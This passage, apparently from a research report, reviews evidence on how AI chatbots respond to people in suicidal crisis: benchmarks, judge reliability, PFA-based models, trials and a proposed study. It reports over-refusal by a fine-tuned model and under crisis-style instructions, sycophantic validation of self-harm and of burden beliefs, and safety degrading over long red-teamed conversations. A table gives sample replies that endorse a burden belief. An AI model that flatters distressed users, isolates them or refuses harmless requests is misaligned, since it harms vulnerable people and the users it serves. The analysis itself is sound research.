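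The rest probably comes from what each test rewards. A model that asks one question at a time can do well over 20 turns with a simulated patient who answers. In a three-message conversation where only the last reply counts, a model does better if it puts everything into that reply. K-Bench also tested each model in several configurations, and more reasoning raised Fable 5's risk score by 2.9 points. Both results can be correct, and neither shows that Fable 5 is the best choice, or a mediocre one, for someone in crisis.

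Which model ranks first can also depend on how a test weighs avoiding harm against giving help. GPT-5.2 would have ranked first in mPACT if only harm avoidance had counted. In DistressBench, the models score so similarly on avoiding harm that it barely affects the ranking, and they differ mostly in the help they give.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as adequate help. Nepal and colleagues found that 99.8% of first referrals in their conversations named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. Yet Rein and colleagues report that when Bentley and colleagues used VERA-MH to test ten general-purpose models, none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care. Both findings can be true because VERA-MH requires much more than a phone number. A reply can fail if it doesn't ask what stands in the way of getting help, or doesn't encourage both professional care and contact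 with a trusted person. By that standard, many replies that would satisfy California's law are potentially harmful. The standard is clinically sensible, but a score of 30 out of 100 could be misread as meaning that most users get no referral.

### Who does the judging

Almost all large tests now use language models as judges, because clinicians could not grade tens of thousands of replies. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) gave early reason to be wary of this. It describes a test with 24 scenarios, in which three models rated possible replies to a suicidal patient. Two did as well as mental health professionals or better, but Gemini did about as well as untrained school staff (McBain, 2025). All three tended to rate replies as more appropriate than experts did.

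Newer judges agree with clinicians much better, partly because they answer narrow questions rather than give an overall impression. Some are still stricter than others: in DistressBench, Llama 4 Maverick graded the same replies about 13 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. A different panel of judges scored the models 4.5 points lower on average but ranked them in nearly the same order. Comparisons within one test are therefore fairly dependable, but a claim that a model is "88% safe" would be meaningless because the score depends on the judges.

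Agreement with clinicians is also a less reliable measure when clinicians disagree with each other. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians agreed on the severity of a patient's suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. They mostly differed by one step, often between high and imminent risk, which with a real patient could determine whether anyone calls an ambulance.

Some of the organisations that design these tests also sell mental health products. Spring Health, a mental healthcare company, co-led the development of VERA-MH, and all six clinicians in the validation study worked there. Mathew's *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* reports that the company's own system scored 82 out of 100, higher than general chatbots. The system had first scored 76, and the company then changed its protocols in the areas where the test had shown weaknesses. Those changes may well have helped users, but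 a company that helps design a test and revises its system after a first attempt will usually score higher than one whose system is being tested for the first time.

Belli and colleagues published the VERA-MH profiles so that anyone could inspect and criticise the test, though they accept that developers could tune a model to them. Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's conversations secret, which makes cheating harder but means outsiders must trust the scores. DistressBench is a compromise, with half of its conversations public and half private.

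### Does a better score mean that people are better off?

Nobody has shown that a higher score on any of these tests predicts a benefit to a real person. Rein and colleagues do not claim that their scores correlate with real-world harm. Vowels and colleagues state that they measured whether conversations followed a rubric, not whether anyone sought help or felt better. The trial of PFA training in Sierra Leone had the same limit.

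The simulated users may also be unlike real ones. Vowels and colleagues found that their simulated users' language was much like that of 50 real people talking to a chatbot. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison can't show whether the simulated suicidal users were realistic.

Stamatis and Hull (2026) object that most safety tests are small and simulated, and that it is unknown how closely they match the way people actually write. They audited more than 20,000 real conversations with an AI built for mental health support. Stamatis works for Slingshot AI, which makes the product, so an outside audit would be more convincing. Even real transcripts usually don't show whether the user called a friend, went to sleep or attempted suicide after they stopped typing.

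To learn how scores relate to outcomes, researchers would have to follow users of chatbots with different scores and track whether they got help or remained suicidal. Comparing users who had chosen their own chatbot wouldn't be enough, because people in different mental states may prefer different chatbots. The tests also provide little evidence about conversations that last for weeks, in which a chatbot's steady agreement may do more harm than one poor reply.

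Until such evidence exists, a bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. A company doesn't need a trial to know that a blank reply to an agitated person is a fault, or that a model should ask a suicidal user whether they are safe. But if one model meets 75% of a rubric's criteria and another meets 80%, nobody yet knows whether Sam would be safer with the second.

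## Do people fare better when an AI follows these frameworks?

Researchers have built PFA into several language models, but have judged those models by the text they produce. A few trials have followed real people who got automated help while in distress, but that help wasn't PFA. Both kinds of study are informative, but they don't show whether people in distress fare better when an AI gives PFA-style replies.

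### Building the frameworks into a model

A developer can get a model to follow a framework by describing it in the model's instructions or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples. Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried both in *PSYCHOSAFE*. To make refusals more useful, they gave each one four parts: a kind but clear no, a calming or self-help step, a referral, and a short hopeful closing. For suicide and self-harm, the self-help step draws mainly on PFA, Mental Health First Aid, QPR and safety planning.

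Their dataset pairs 8,019 risky prompts with such refusals. Of the prompts, 2,578 concern suicide or self-harm, and the rest concern drugs, weapons, violence and sexual crimes. The team wrote only 14 replies and used each one for hundreds of prompts.

They tested both approaches on an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B. A larger model then graded the replies to 500 new prompts.

| | Generic instructions | PsychoSafe instructions | Fine-tuned model, generic instructions |
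|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Named outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Used a psychological technique (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Relevant to the message (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Overall (0 to 100) | 71.9 | 92.0 | 82.7 |

With the new instructions, the score rose from 71.9 to 92.0, which the paper reports as a 28.1% improvement. Some of that rise was almost guaranteed, because the grader gives points for naming outside help and using a psychological technique, and the instructions call for both. The result shows that a company can get this style of reply without retraining a model, but it doesn't show that the style is right for people in acute distress.

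Fine-tuning made referrals nearly universal but made the replies less relevant. The fine-tuned model often gave a generic crisis reply. It responded to some factual questions as if they were crises, and sometimes to a victim or witness of violence as if that person were planning it. Such errors might be expected from a model fine-tuned on 14 replies. The new PsychoSafe instructions also led to more refusals on a separate test of harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, where the model refused 24.0%, compared with 12.4% under the generic instructions.

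The format also works badly for some people in distress. Opening with a gentle refusal makes sense when someone asks for dangerous information. But Sam, who wrote that his friends would be better off without him, hadn't asked for anything, so a refusal would be baffling.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2025), in *PanicToCalm*, used PFA for panic attacks. It would be very hard to record real conversations with people in the middle of one, so they made a dataset, PACE, in four steps:

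1. They collected first-person accounts of panic attacks from Reddit. A language model picked out where each person was, what set off the attack, and how their physical symptoms, feelings and thoughts made one another worse. This gave 1,226 profiles.
2. They added invented settings and triggers, such as a packed concert, to bring the total to 9,997.
3. A model wrote a conversation for each profile in WHO's three stages. In "look", the counsellor finds out how the person is and guides them somewhere safe. "Listen" consists of breathing, grounding and reassurance, and "link" encourages the person to see a professional later.
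4. They removed badly formatted or low-quality conversations, which left 8,263.

This stretches PFA beyond its original purpose, since someone who panics in a shopping centre may not have been through a crisis event.

Lee and colleagues then trained a small model, PACER, on these conversations. In a second round of training, GPT-4o played a panicking client. PACER wrote ten replies at each turn, and GPT-4o scored the suitable ones for empathy and for how clearly they told the client what to do. This round trained PACER to favor replies like the highest-scoring ones over replies like the lowest-scoring ones.

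With 200 new simulated clients, the first sign of calm came after an average of 7.17 turns when PACER was the counsellor, compared with 10.81 when GPT-4o was. GPT-4o had also played the clients, supplied the training scores and graded the results, so the researchers repeated the comparison with Gemini 2.0 as client and judge, and PACER still did better. That makes it less likely that GPT-4o's bias explains the result, but simulated clients have no physical stress response, so the number of turns is weak evidence of how soon a real person would feel calmer.

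Six human raters compared replies from PACER and GPT-4o. The three with professional counselling backgrounds preferred PACER in 66.0% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 30.3%, while the three who had experienced panic or anxiety disorders were evenly split (41.7% to 42.3%). The counsellors cared more about clear directions, and the people with lived experience gave more weight to empathy and feeling understood. Six raters are too few for a firm conclusion, and none was having a panic attack at the time, but the difference between the groups is a reason not to rely only on clinicians to decide what a good reply is.

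An earlier system, PFA-GPT, combined software that detects distress with a version of GPT-3.5 trained on therapy transcripts. *Emotion‐aware psychological first aid* (Taiwo and Al‐Bander, 2025) reports 93% accuracy for the detector and a score above 83% for the similarity of the chatbot's text to a reference text. A high similarity score does not rule out errors such as a wrong phone number.

### A suicide chatbot that no suicidal person tested

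Cui, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*, instructed GPT-4 to follow five steps in a conversation: calm the person, build trust, explore what caused the crisis, look for solutions, and ask the person to commit to following the plan and not self-harming for now. The last step closely resembles a no-suicide contract, for which there is no evidence of benefit, although here it comes with a plan.

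Twenty psychology professionals played a suicidal user talking to a chatbot, then filled in a questionnaire about it. Their average ratings ranged from 5.93 to 6.33 out of 7. The study had no comparison chatbot and didn't measure suicidal thoughts. Some questionnaires may also be missing, because 20 whole-number ratings can't average 6.33, while 15 could produce every average in the paper.

Cui and colleagues say they didn't test the chatbot on people at risk because an unproven system could harm them. That was responsible, but it means the study can't support their conclusion that the chatbot effectively helps people with suicidal thoughts. They plan a small test with real users, overseen by an ethics committee.

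### Does it help to ask what stands in the way?

The trials that come closest to testing part of a gatekeeper's job used short fixed messages rather than a language model. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied users of Koko, an anonymous peer-support app. In 2017 the app randomly assigned everyone who signed up to one of two versions. Software then identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators reviewing unclear cases.

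All of these users saw a list of crisis services. Those in the treatment group were then asked how likely they were to use one, and only 21.8% said "very likely". The others could tap a reason for their reluctance and read two or three sentences about it. Someone who feared a visit from the police, for example, learned that crisis lines rarely send emergency services.

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) reports a Dutch trial of the same idea. The participants had taken a self-test on the website of 113, the national helpline. They had severe suicidal thoughts and were not very likely to contact the helpline.

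| | Jaroszewski and colleagues | Van der Burgt |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 1,580 | 1,222 |
| What both groups got | A list of crisis services | A question about what put them off the helpline |
| What only the treatment group got | Questions about their likelihood of using a service and what put them off, then a matching answer | An answer matched to their reason, instead of general advice |
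| Main outcome | Said, hours later, that they had used a service | Clicked on a link to the helpline straight afterwards |
| Result, treatment against comparison | 48.9% against 39.8% (p = .02) | 33.1% against 35.7% (p = .38) |
| Provided no final data | 58.7% | 36.8% |

On Koko, the extra exchange led about one more person in 11 to use a crisis service, if the people who replied were typical and answered accurately. If everyone who didn't reply had used no service, 20.5% of people would have used one with the exchange and 16.1% without it, or one more person in 23. Either increase would justify adding a few sentences of text.

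These answers may be unreliable, though. Among users who had said they weren't in crisis and that Koko's software was wrong, 40.7% later reported using a crisis service, about the same share as everyone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some of these users had been in crisis after all. It could also mean that some people said they had used a service when they had only looked at the list. Morris co-founded Koko, which is another reason for an independent group to repeat the study.

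The Dutch trial differs from the Koko trial in that its comparison group also had to say what put them off. It therefore tested only whether a tailored answer works better than general advice, and found no sign that it does. Both results could hold if most of the effect in the Koko trial came from asking the question, perhaps because it makes people reconsider a decision they made automatically. Alternatively, the Koko result may reflect what people say rather than what they do. Dutch participants who got the tailored answer also said they were more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale), but they clicked no more often.

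The Koko trial gives some support for asking users why they are refusing help, which chatbots were found to almost never do. Neither trial suggests that asking discourages people. A language model could also follow up on an unexpected answer, which a menu can't do, but neither trial tested that.

In both trials, users' satisfaction was a poor guide to what they did. On Koko, about three-quarters of users said the bot had done a good job. That share didn't differ significantly between the two groups, although one group reported using crisis services more. In the Dutch trial, the treatment group was more satisfied but no more likely to click.

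### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a chatbot built on a language model tested several weeks of treatment rather than first aid. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Therabot's developers, at Dartmouth College, trained it on dialogues that followed cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. For four weeks it sent people daily prompts to talk to it, and they could use it without prompts for four more.

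Symptoms improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list in all three groups. Hepburn, in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, reports that depression symptoms fell by about 51% in four weeks with Therabot, but people on the waiting list also improved. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that depression scores fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 without it, so the improvement without Therabot was more than two-fifths as large. As in the Chilean trial of PFA, the extra attention could account for some of the remaining difference.

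The trial offers little evidence about suicidal users. A copy of its registration, Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*, lists people in treatment for active suicidality among those it excluded. Some participants did express suicidal thoughts, however, and the way Therabot handled them is a useful model. When its software detected a possible crisis, three things happened:

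- Therabot kept talking and tried to help.
- A flashing button let the person contact 988, Crisis Text Line or emergency services directly.
- A member of staff called or texted to assess the person and connect them to more care if they needed it.

The conversation continued even if the person ignored the button and didn't answer the call. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, told Hepburn that he would much rather people kept using something they were already willing to engage with.

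Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. These are small numbers for a trial in which people sent an average of 260 messages each. But the trial tested a chatbot supervised by clinicians and researchers, so its results don't apply to an unsupervised one.

### What people in crisis want, and whether a machine can give it

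Of the Koko users who were reluctant to use a crisis service, 53.1% chose "I just want to chat" as a reason, 42.5% didn't want anyone to call the police, 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense, and 19.7% didn't trust professionals. People could choose more than one reason. In the Dutch trial, the most common reason was that people didn't think their problems were serious enough, although everyone in the trial had severe suicidal thoughts.

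The first answer poses a problem for a chatbot's designers. If someone just wants to chat, a warm reply from the chatbot may satisfy the wish that might otherwise have led them to a friend, but a chatbot that declines to chat offers them nothing they want.

Knowing that the listener is a machine doesn't seem to stop people from confiding in it, and for some it is an advantage. Cui and colleagues cite earlier research in which some people preferred confiding in a virtual agent because they were less afraid of how they would come across. Therabot has a robot avatar to remind users that they are talking to a machine, but they still rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with a human therapist. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a similar result for trust. Jacobson told Hepburn that participants felt they could let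 their guard down because they knew Therabot wouldn't judge them.

None of this shows that sympathy from a machine works as well as sympathy from a person. Everyone in the Therabot trial knew it was software, so there was no comparison group that believed a person was replying. To isolate the effect of knowing, researchers would have to give people the same sympathetic reply and tell only some of them that an AI wrote it. Deceiving the others might be acceptable with volunteers who are mildly upset, but not with someone who is suicidal. Results from those volunteers might not hold for suicidal people, since someone who feels like a burden may value a listener that can't get tired of them, or may take its sympathy as proof that no human cares.

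### What happens after a referral

There is far more research on whether chatbots refer people to help than on what those people do next. Earlier research on social media had a similar gap. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that little research had examined whether young people use the crisis lines that platforms show them automatically.

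User surveys partly answer this question. CrisisTalk, an online publication about crisis care, reports that 41% of young people who had used generative AI for their mental health did not recall it encouraging them to get professional help. This figure may not be comparable with the test results, in which nearly every chatbot immediately recommends help to a suicidal user, because many of these young people may have had milder problems that didn't call for a referral.

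Crisis services can study the people who reach them after using a chatbot. *Natural Language Processing Analysis of Discussions about Chatbots In Crisis Conversations* (Olson, Madeira and Zuromski, 2026) describes an analysis, mostly by researchers at Crisis Text Line, of what people said about chatbots in more than 12,000 conversations. Such data could show what led someone from a chatbot to a counsellor, but not how many others got the same referral and never used it. AI companies could measure that better than anyone, at least for users who tap on a link, but a tap doesn't show that the person went on to talk to someone.

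### A trial that could settle it

A trial could test directly whether PFA-style replies are better than a hotline message. It would be for adults who tell a chatbot that they are having suicidal thoughts, and would randomly assign them to one of three versions:

- **Hotline message.** The chatbot gives a local crisis line and encourages the person to use it. It repeats this if suicide comes up again, and otherwise answers as usual.
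- **PFA-style replies.** The chatbot gives the same crisis line, then acknowledges the person's feelings, helps them calm down and get through the next hour, asks what puts them off seeking help, and works with them on contacting someone they know.
- **Friendly conversation.** The chatbot gives the same crisis line and listens sympathetically, but leaves out the other PFA steps.

The third group would show whether the PFA steps provide any benefit beyond kind attention. All three versions would ask whether the person is in immediate danger, and none would end the conversation. PsychoSafe's results suggest that instructions alone could produce the three styles, so every group could use the same underlying model.

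A 2026 trial protocol by Morgiève and colleagues, cited by the parents' advice site Screenwise, is a partial precedent. The trial compares two groups of suicidal young people, one contacted by a professional over social media and the other given a list of resources. Using a chatbot instead of the professional would cost much less, but the trial would be much harder to justify ethically.

The main outcome would be the severity of suicidal thoughts a week later, measured with a short questionnaire such as the one in the Dutch trial. The second would be whether, within 24 hours, the person had talked to another human being, such as a counsellor, doctor or friend, about how they felt. PFA-style replies should count as better only if they reduce suicidal thoughts without making people less likely to talk to someone. A soothing chatbot might make Sam feel better but less likely to wake his flatmate.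 With permission, researchers would also use health records to track suicide attempts and deaths for six months.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose that 40% of the hotline group talk to someone within a day, and the researchers want a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 45%. They would need answers from about 2,050 people in each group. If only 41.3% answered, as on Koko, they would have to start with about 5,000 per group. To detect a fall in suicide attempts from 3% to 2.25%, they would need complete records for about 9,500 people per group. Most clinics could not recruit that many people, but a company with as many users as OpenAI could.

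Consent is the hardest ethical problem. Koko's users had accepted terms that allowed research, but few people read such terms, and nobody asked them about this particular trial. The Dutch researchers asked for consent from people who were already suicidal. It would be better to invite users when they are well, explain the trial, and include them only if they later disclose suicidal thoughts. Most volunteers would never disclose any, so the company would have to sign up many more people than the trial needs.

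Other safeguards would include:

- trained staff available at all hours, who contact anyone who has hurt themselves or is about to, whichever group that person is in;
- a clear explanation, before anyone joins, of who may read their messages and when staff would call emergency services;
- an independent board that sees the results as they come in and can stop the trial if one group is doing worse;
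- people who have been suicidal among those who write the replies and choose the outcomes;
- researchers outside the company to run the follow-up and publish the results, whatever they are.

The staff would make the trial safer but less sensitive, because the people in most danger would get the same human help in every group. Any difference between the chatbots would then come mainly from people who were suicidal but not about to act.

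## Can steady validation from a machine do harm?

PFA and crisis calls are short, and both are meant to leave the person in touch with someone else. A chatbot is available every night, never has to end the conversation, and may remember what the person said last week. The most serious objection to modelling chatbots on crisis care comes from this difference. Sympathy that helps someone through half an hour might do harm if it comes every night for six months and takes the place of other people.

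Companies may also have a reason to keep the conversation going. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its goal isn't to hold people's attention. But The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 listed "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. The company may have changed its mind, but it still earns more if people come back. A crisis line has the opposite incentive, since a caller who stays on for three hours keeps others waiting.

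### Validating a feeling and endorsing a conclusion

Validation means telling a person that their feelings make sense. Endorsement means agreeing with what the person has concluded from those feelings. The difference matters a lot when someone says they are a burden, because feeling like a burden is one of the two feelings that the interpersonal theory links to the desire for suicide. These invented replies show how close the two can be:

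| The person writes | A reply that validates the feeling | A reply that endorses the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm a burden on my family." | "That sounds exhausting to carry around. Did something happen today that made it worse?" | "It does sound as though you've needed a lot from them." |
| "They're all tired of me." | "It hurts to think that. Has anyone said so, or is it more of a feeling?" | "You know them better than anyone." |
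| "I can't tell my sister. She has enough to cope with." | "I can see you want to protect her. What would she say if she knew how bad tonight is?" | "That's thoughtful of you. You can always tell me instead." |

A filter for dangerous content would probably let through every reply in the right-hand column, because none of them is cruel or mentions suicide. The last reply gives the person a reason not to call their sister, though it may sound the kindest.

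Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief. The model also sometimes validated people's fears about seeking help and slightly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. These remarks came in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the person to other people, but Anthropic still considers them undesirable. Some people do feel relief after hurting themselves, but telling them so can endorse self-harm as a way of coping. A reply such as "I can see how badly you want this to stop" acknowledges the need for relief without recommending the method.

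One careless reply probably does little damage, but repeated ones might do more. A friend who hears "I'm a burden" for the thirtieth time may argue, get frightened or phone someone, while a chatbot may respond with the same gentle agreement each time. This could plausibly make the belief feel confirmed, but none of the studies described here measured whether it does so in suicidal people.

### Why models tend to agree

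Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that is wrong or harmful, comes partly from training. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for its better replies. Anthropic says it decides which replies are better using both people's feedback and its own ideas about Claude's character.

Suppose people compare two replies to a user who says his friends have abandoned him. One reply agrees that the friends behaved badly, and the other asks whether there could be another explanation. If people prefer the first a little more often, training over thousands of such comparisons will push the model towards agreement. The people giving feedback see only the reply, not whether the user called his friends the following week, so the reward doesn't reflect any harm that agreement may have done.

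Training a model to disagree more can also make its pushback feel excessive to users, as Anthropic found with Claude Haiku 4.5. In December 2025 Anthropic gave three models older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, and checked whether they changed course. Haiku 4.5 did so appropriately 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. These low percentages may exaggerate the problem, because Anthropic hadn't picked out conversations with bad replies and some may have needed no correction. All three models were much less sycophantic than the older Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations that each model handled from the start.

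### Why long conversations are harder

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. If it has agreed with someone twenty times, agreeing again is the most consistent way to continue. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might recommend a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates those safeguards.

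Independent research mostly agrees. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), models became less committed to their first position as users kept exploring alternatives, and could end up validating a wrong self-diagnosis. Cheng, Kang and Jiang (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested three models in long mental health conversations. They argue that the main danger is now a gradual loss of boundaries as a model tries to comfort someone, since filters already catch the obviously dangerous words. A model's first reply is therefore a poor guide to its later ones, as *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) also found.

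Some failures come early, however. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), 54.8% of harmful responses came in the first two stages of a simulated crisis, when people expressed their distress indirectly. Models also did much worse at the most extreme stages. A company that fixed only how its model responds in long conversations would leave the early failures in place.

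It is also hard to show that a model gets worse as a conversation goes on. In DistressBench, the average score was 74.2% for single messages and 68.5% for conversations of several messages. Rein and colleagues couldn't say why, since the longer conversations may have been harder or had stricter rubrics. They asked clinicians to rate each reply separately to see whether quality declined, but the clinicians' agreement was barely better than chance, so the researchers withdrew the analysis.

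### Twenty conversations meant to go wrong

DistressBench also has an annex of 20 much longer conversations, each with about 40 messages from the user. Red-teamers, people whose job is to make a system fail, talked live to one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Contributors then labelled each conversation as a whole. They found at least one violation in 18 of the 20:

- sycophantic engagement with someone in crisis, in 15 conversations;
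- encouragement of emotional dependence and isolation, in 10;
- reinforcement of delusions or psychosis, in 10.

One conversation had all five kinds of violation that the contributors were looking for, including help with causing harm and romanticising suicide.

The annex shows that one model can fail in these ways under sustained pressure. The 90% failure rate in long conversations doesn't measure how often this happens to ordinary users, because the red-teamers were trying to cause violations and concentrated on five of the benchmark's 23 kinds of situation, where they had found long sessions most productive. Half of the conversations were about psychosis. The annex also can't show how other models compare, and because its labels don't apply to individual replies, it can't show when in a conversation the trouble began.

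### Have newer models improved?

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected as likely to go wrong. In May 2026 it announced a further 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model already safe 95% of the time couldn't improve by 50%, so the later test must have been harder or measured something else. OpenAI gives no starting level, so the rise could have been from 20% to 30%, for example, or from 60% to 90%.

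In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains more broadly that OpenAI's mental health measures count violations of the company's policy and don't capture whether a reply helps the user.

Anthropic reports actual performance levels for its suicide and self-harm tests. The first two columns show results for models tested without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app.

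| Model | Harmless reply to one risky message | Appropriate throughout a longer conversation | Same, with the Claude app's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (±14) | 100% |

The drop from about 99% to about 60% is alarming, but it isn't all due to safeguards weakening. The test for whole conversations is also stricter, since the model must behave appropriately from beginning to end, whereas a single reply passes if it doesn't help with harm. The last column is encouraging because written instructions closed most of the gap, but another company can build a product on the same model without them.

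A trend is hard to identify. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer conversations, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. The newer models in the table score lower than 86%, but Anthropic revises its tests, so results from different documents may not be comparable. In June 2026 Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 handled discussions of suicide and self-harm. Changes to the app's instructions largely fixed them.

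### Dependence and loneliness

A chatbot that never breaks a rule might still leave people lonelier. In the best-known study of this, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had been at the start.

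The researchers didn't assign how long participants used ChatGPT, though. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, which would produce the same pattern. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the team's two preregistered research questions concerned voice and topic, not time. Participants overall became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could have caused either change.

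The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence of cause and effect, but the differences were tiny. People assigned personal topics finished slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything (a coefficient of 0.03, with loneliness scored from 1 to 4), but less dependent on the chatbot. Participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, so the study provides little evidence about people who confide in one for hours every night.

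In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break increased time spent with others in person and reduced loneliness (p = .03), and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. This is good evidence of an effect, but 84.4% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity. Some of them asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to ChatGPT, which also gave them some company. Participants also knew they had given up AI and may have made an effort to see people.

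*No Better Than a Notebook* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes another experiment, which followed nearly 300 first-term university students for two weeks. Some texted another student, some chatted with a very supportive AI companion, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely. The companion did no worse than the journal, so the experiment shows a lack of benefit rather than harm. But a student who chose the companion over a classmate would still miss a chance to become less lonely.

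The longer-term evidence is correlational. Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), a page on an app maker's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. Each could be increasing the other, or worsening depression could be driving both. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports that in a study led by a Stanford researcher, people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. The article presents confiding as the cause, but low well-being could also lead people to confide more.

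Words such as "addiction" go beyond this evidence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies in which people formed meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots. The studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

### Why withdrawing could be worse

The experiments on loneliness compared AI with alternatives that people could use, such as a classmate or a colleague. At one in the morning, some people have nobody to contact. Others are afraid to call a crisis line or, as Saltz and Leibowicz note, don't know these lines exist. If a chatbot ends the conversation to prevent dependence, these people may have nobody to talk to.

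People may also take the withdrawal personally. Rein and colleagues say they score blank replies as zero because a person in crisis experiences silence as abandonment. They didn't test this premise, but it fits what researchers found about callers who hang up. Fear of judgement was also a common reason for turning to AI, so a chatbot that starts lecturing someone about relying on it may drive them away.

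Continued contact isn't harmful in itself, either. A chatbot that remembers someone could in principle do something like the follow-up contacts in the WHO programme, although people made those contacts and did more than offer sympathy.

If a chatbot kept someone alive overnight, a small increase in loneliness would be acceptable. No trial has shown that a chatbot does this, so the benefit and the harm are both uncertain.

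### What might reduce the harm?

The ASIST trial offers some indirect support for gentle challenge, because trained counsellors in it did more to explore callers' reasons for living. A chatbot can challenge a belief by asking about it, as in the middle column of the table of replies. Asking is less likely to feel like criticism than contradicting the person. The chatbot should do this from the first conversation, because someone who has had weeks of agreement may feel betrayed when the agreement suddenly stops.

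It is easy to make an AI system repeatedly suggest human contact, but it may do so badly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's score for handling emotional reliance, judged against OpenAI's own rules, rose from 0.507 for the August 2025 version to 0.976 for the October version. In OpenAI's sample reply, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers it to real people that it is there to add to what people give them, not to replace them. It then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT easier. The answer might show what puts the user off other people, but the question keeps the conversation about ChatGPT. Asking who they last enjoyed talking to would lead more directly to a person they could call. Asking about a friend by name is also likely to be more useful than repeating the same crisis number.

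A chatbot can also avoid presenting itself as a substitute for other support. In tests about disordered eating, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to promise that it would always be available or to act as a confidant. Anthropic counts this as an improvement, partly because it may encourage people to consider other support.

For someone in acute distress, a fixed limit on session length is riskier than a suggested break because it could cut them off in the middle of a crisis, just as a hard stop does. OpenAI has ChatGPT suggest a break during very long sessions, which the person can ignore. A company could lift a fixed limit for anyone who mentions suicide, but lonely users might then learn that mentioning it keeps the conversation open. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some support to taking breaks, but its participants had signed up to take one and mostly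 used AI for work.

Check-ins that direct users to other people are the closest of these remedies to the WHO programme. With Sam's agreement, a chatbot could message him the next morning to ask whether Leo had helped him call a doctor. A message that only asked how he was feeling would start another conversation with the chatbot, and would look much like any other notification meant to bring users back. Staff would still have to be available in case Sam replied that he was about to attempt suicide. None of the trials described here tested automated check-ins with suicidal people. A company that tried them should judge them by whether people then talked to someone else, not by whether they returned to the app.
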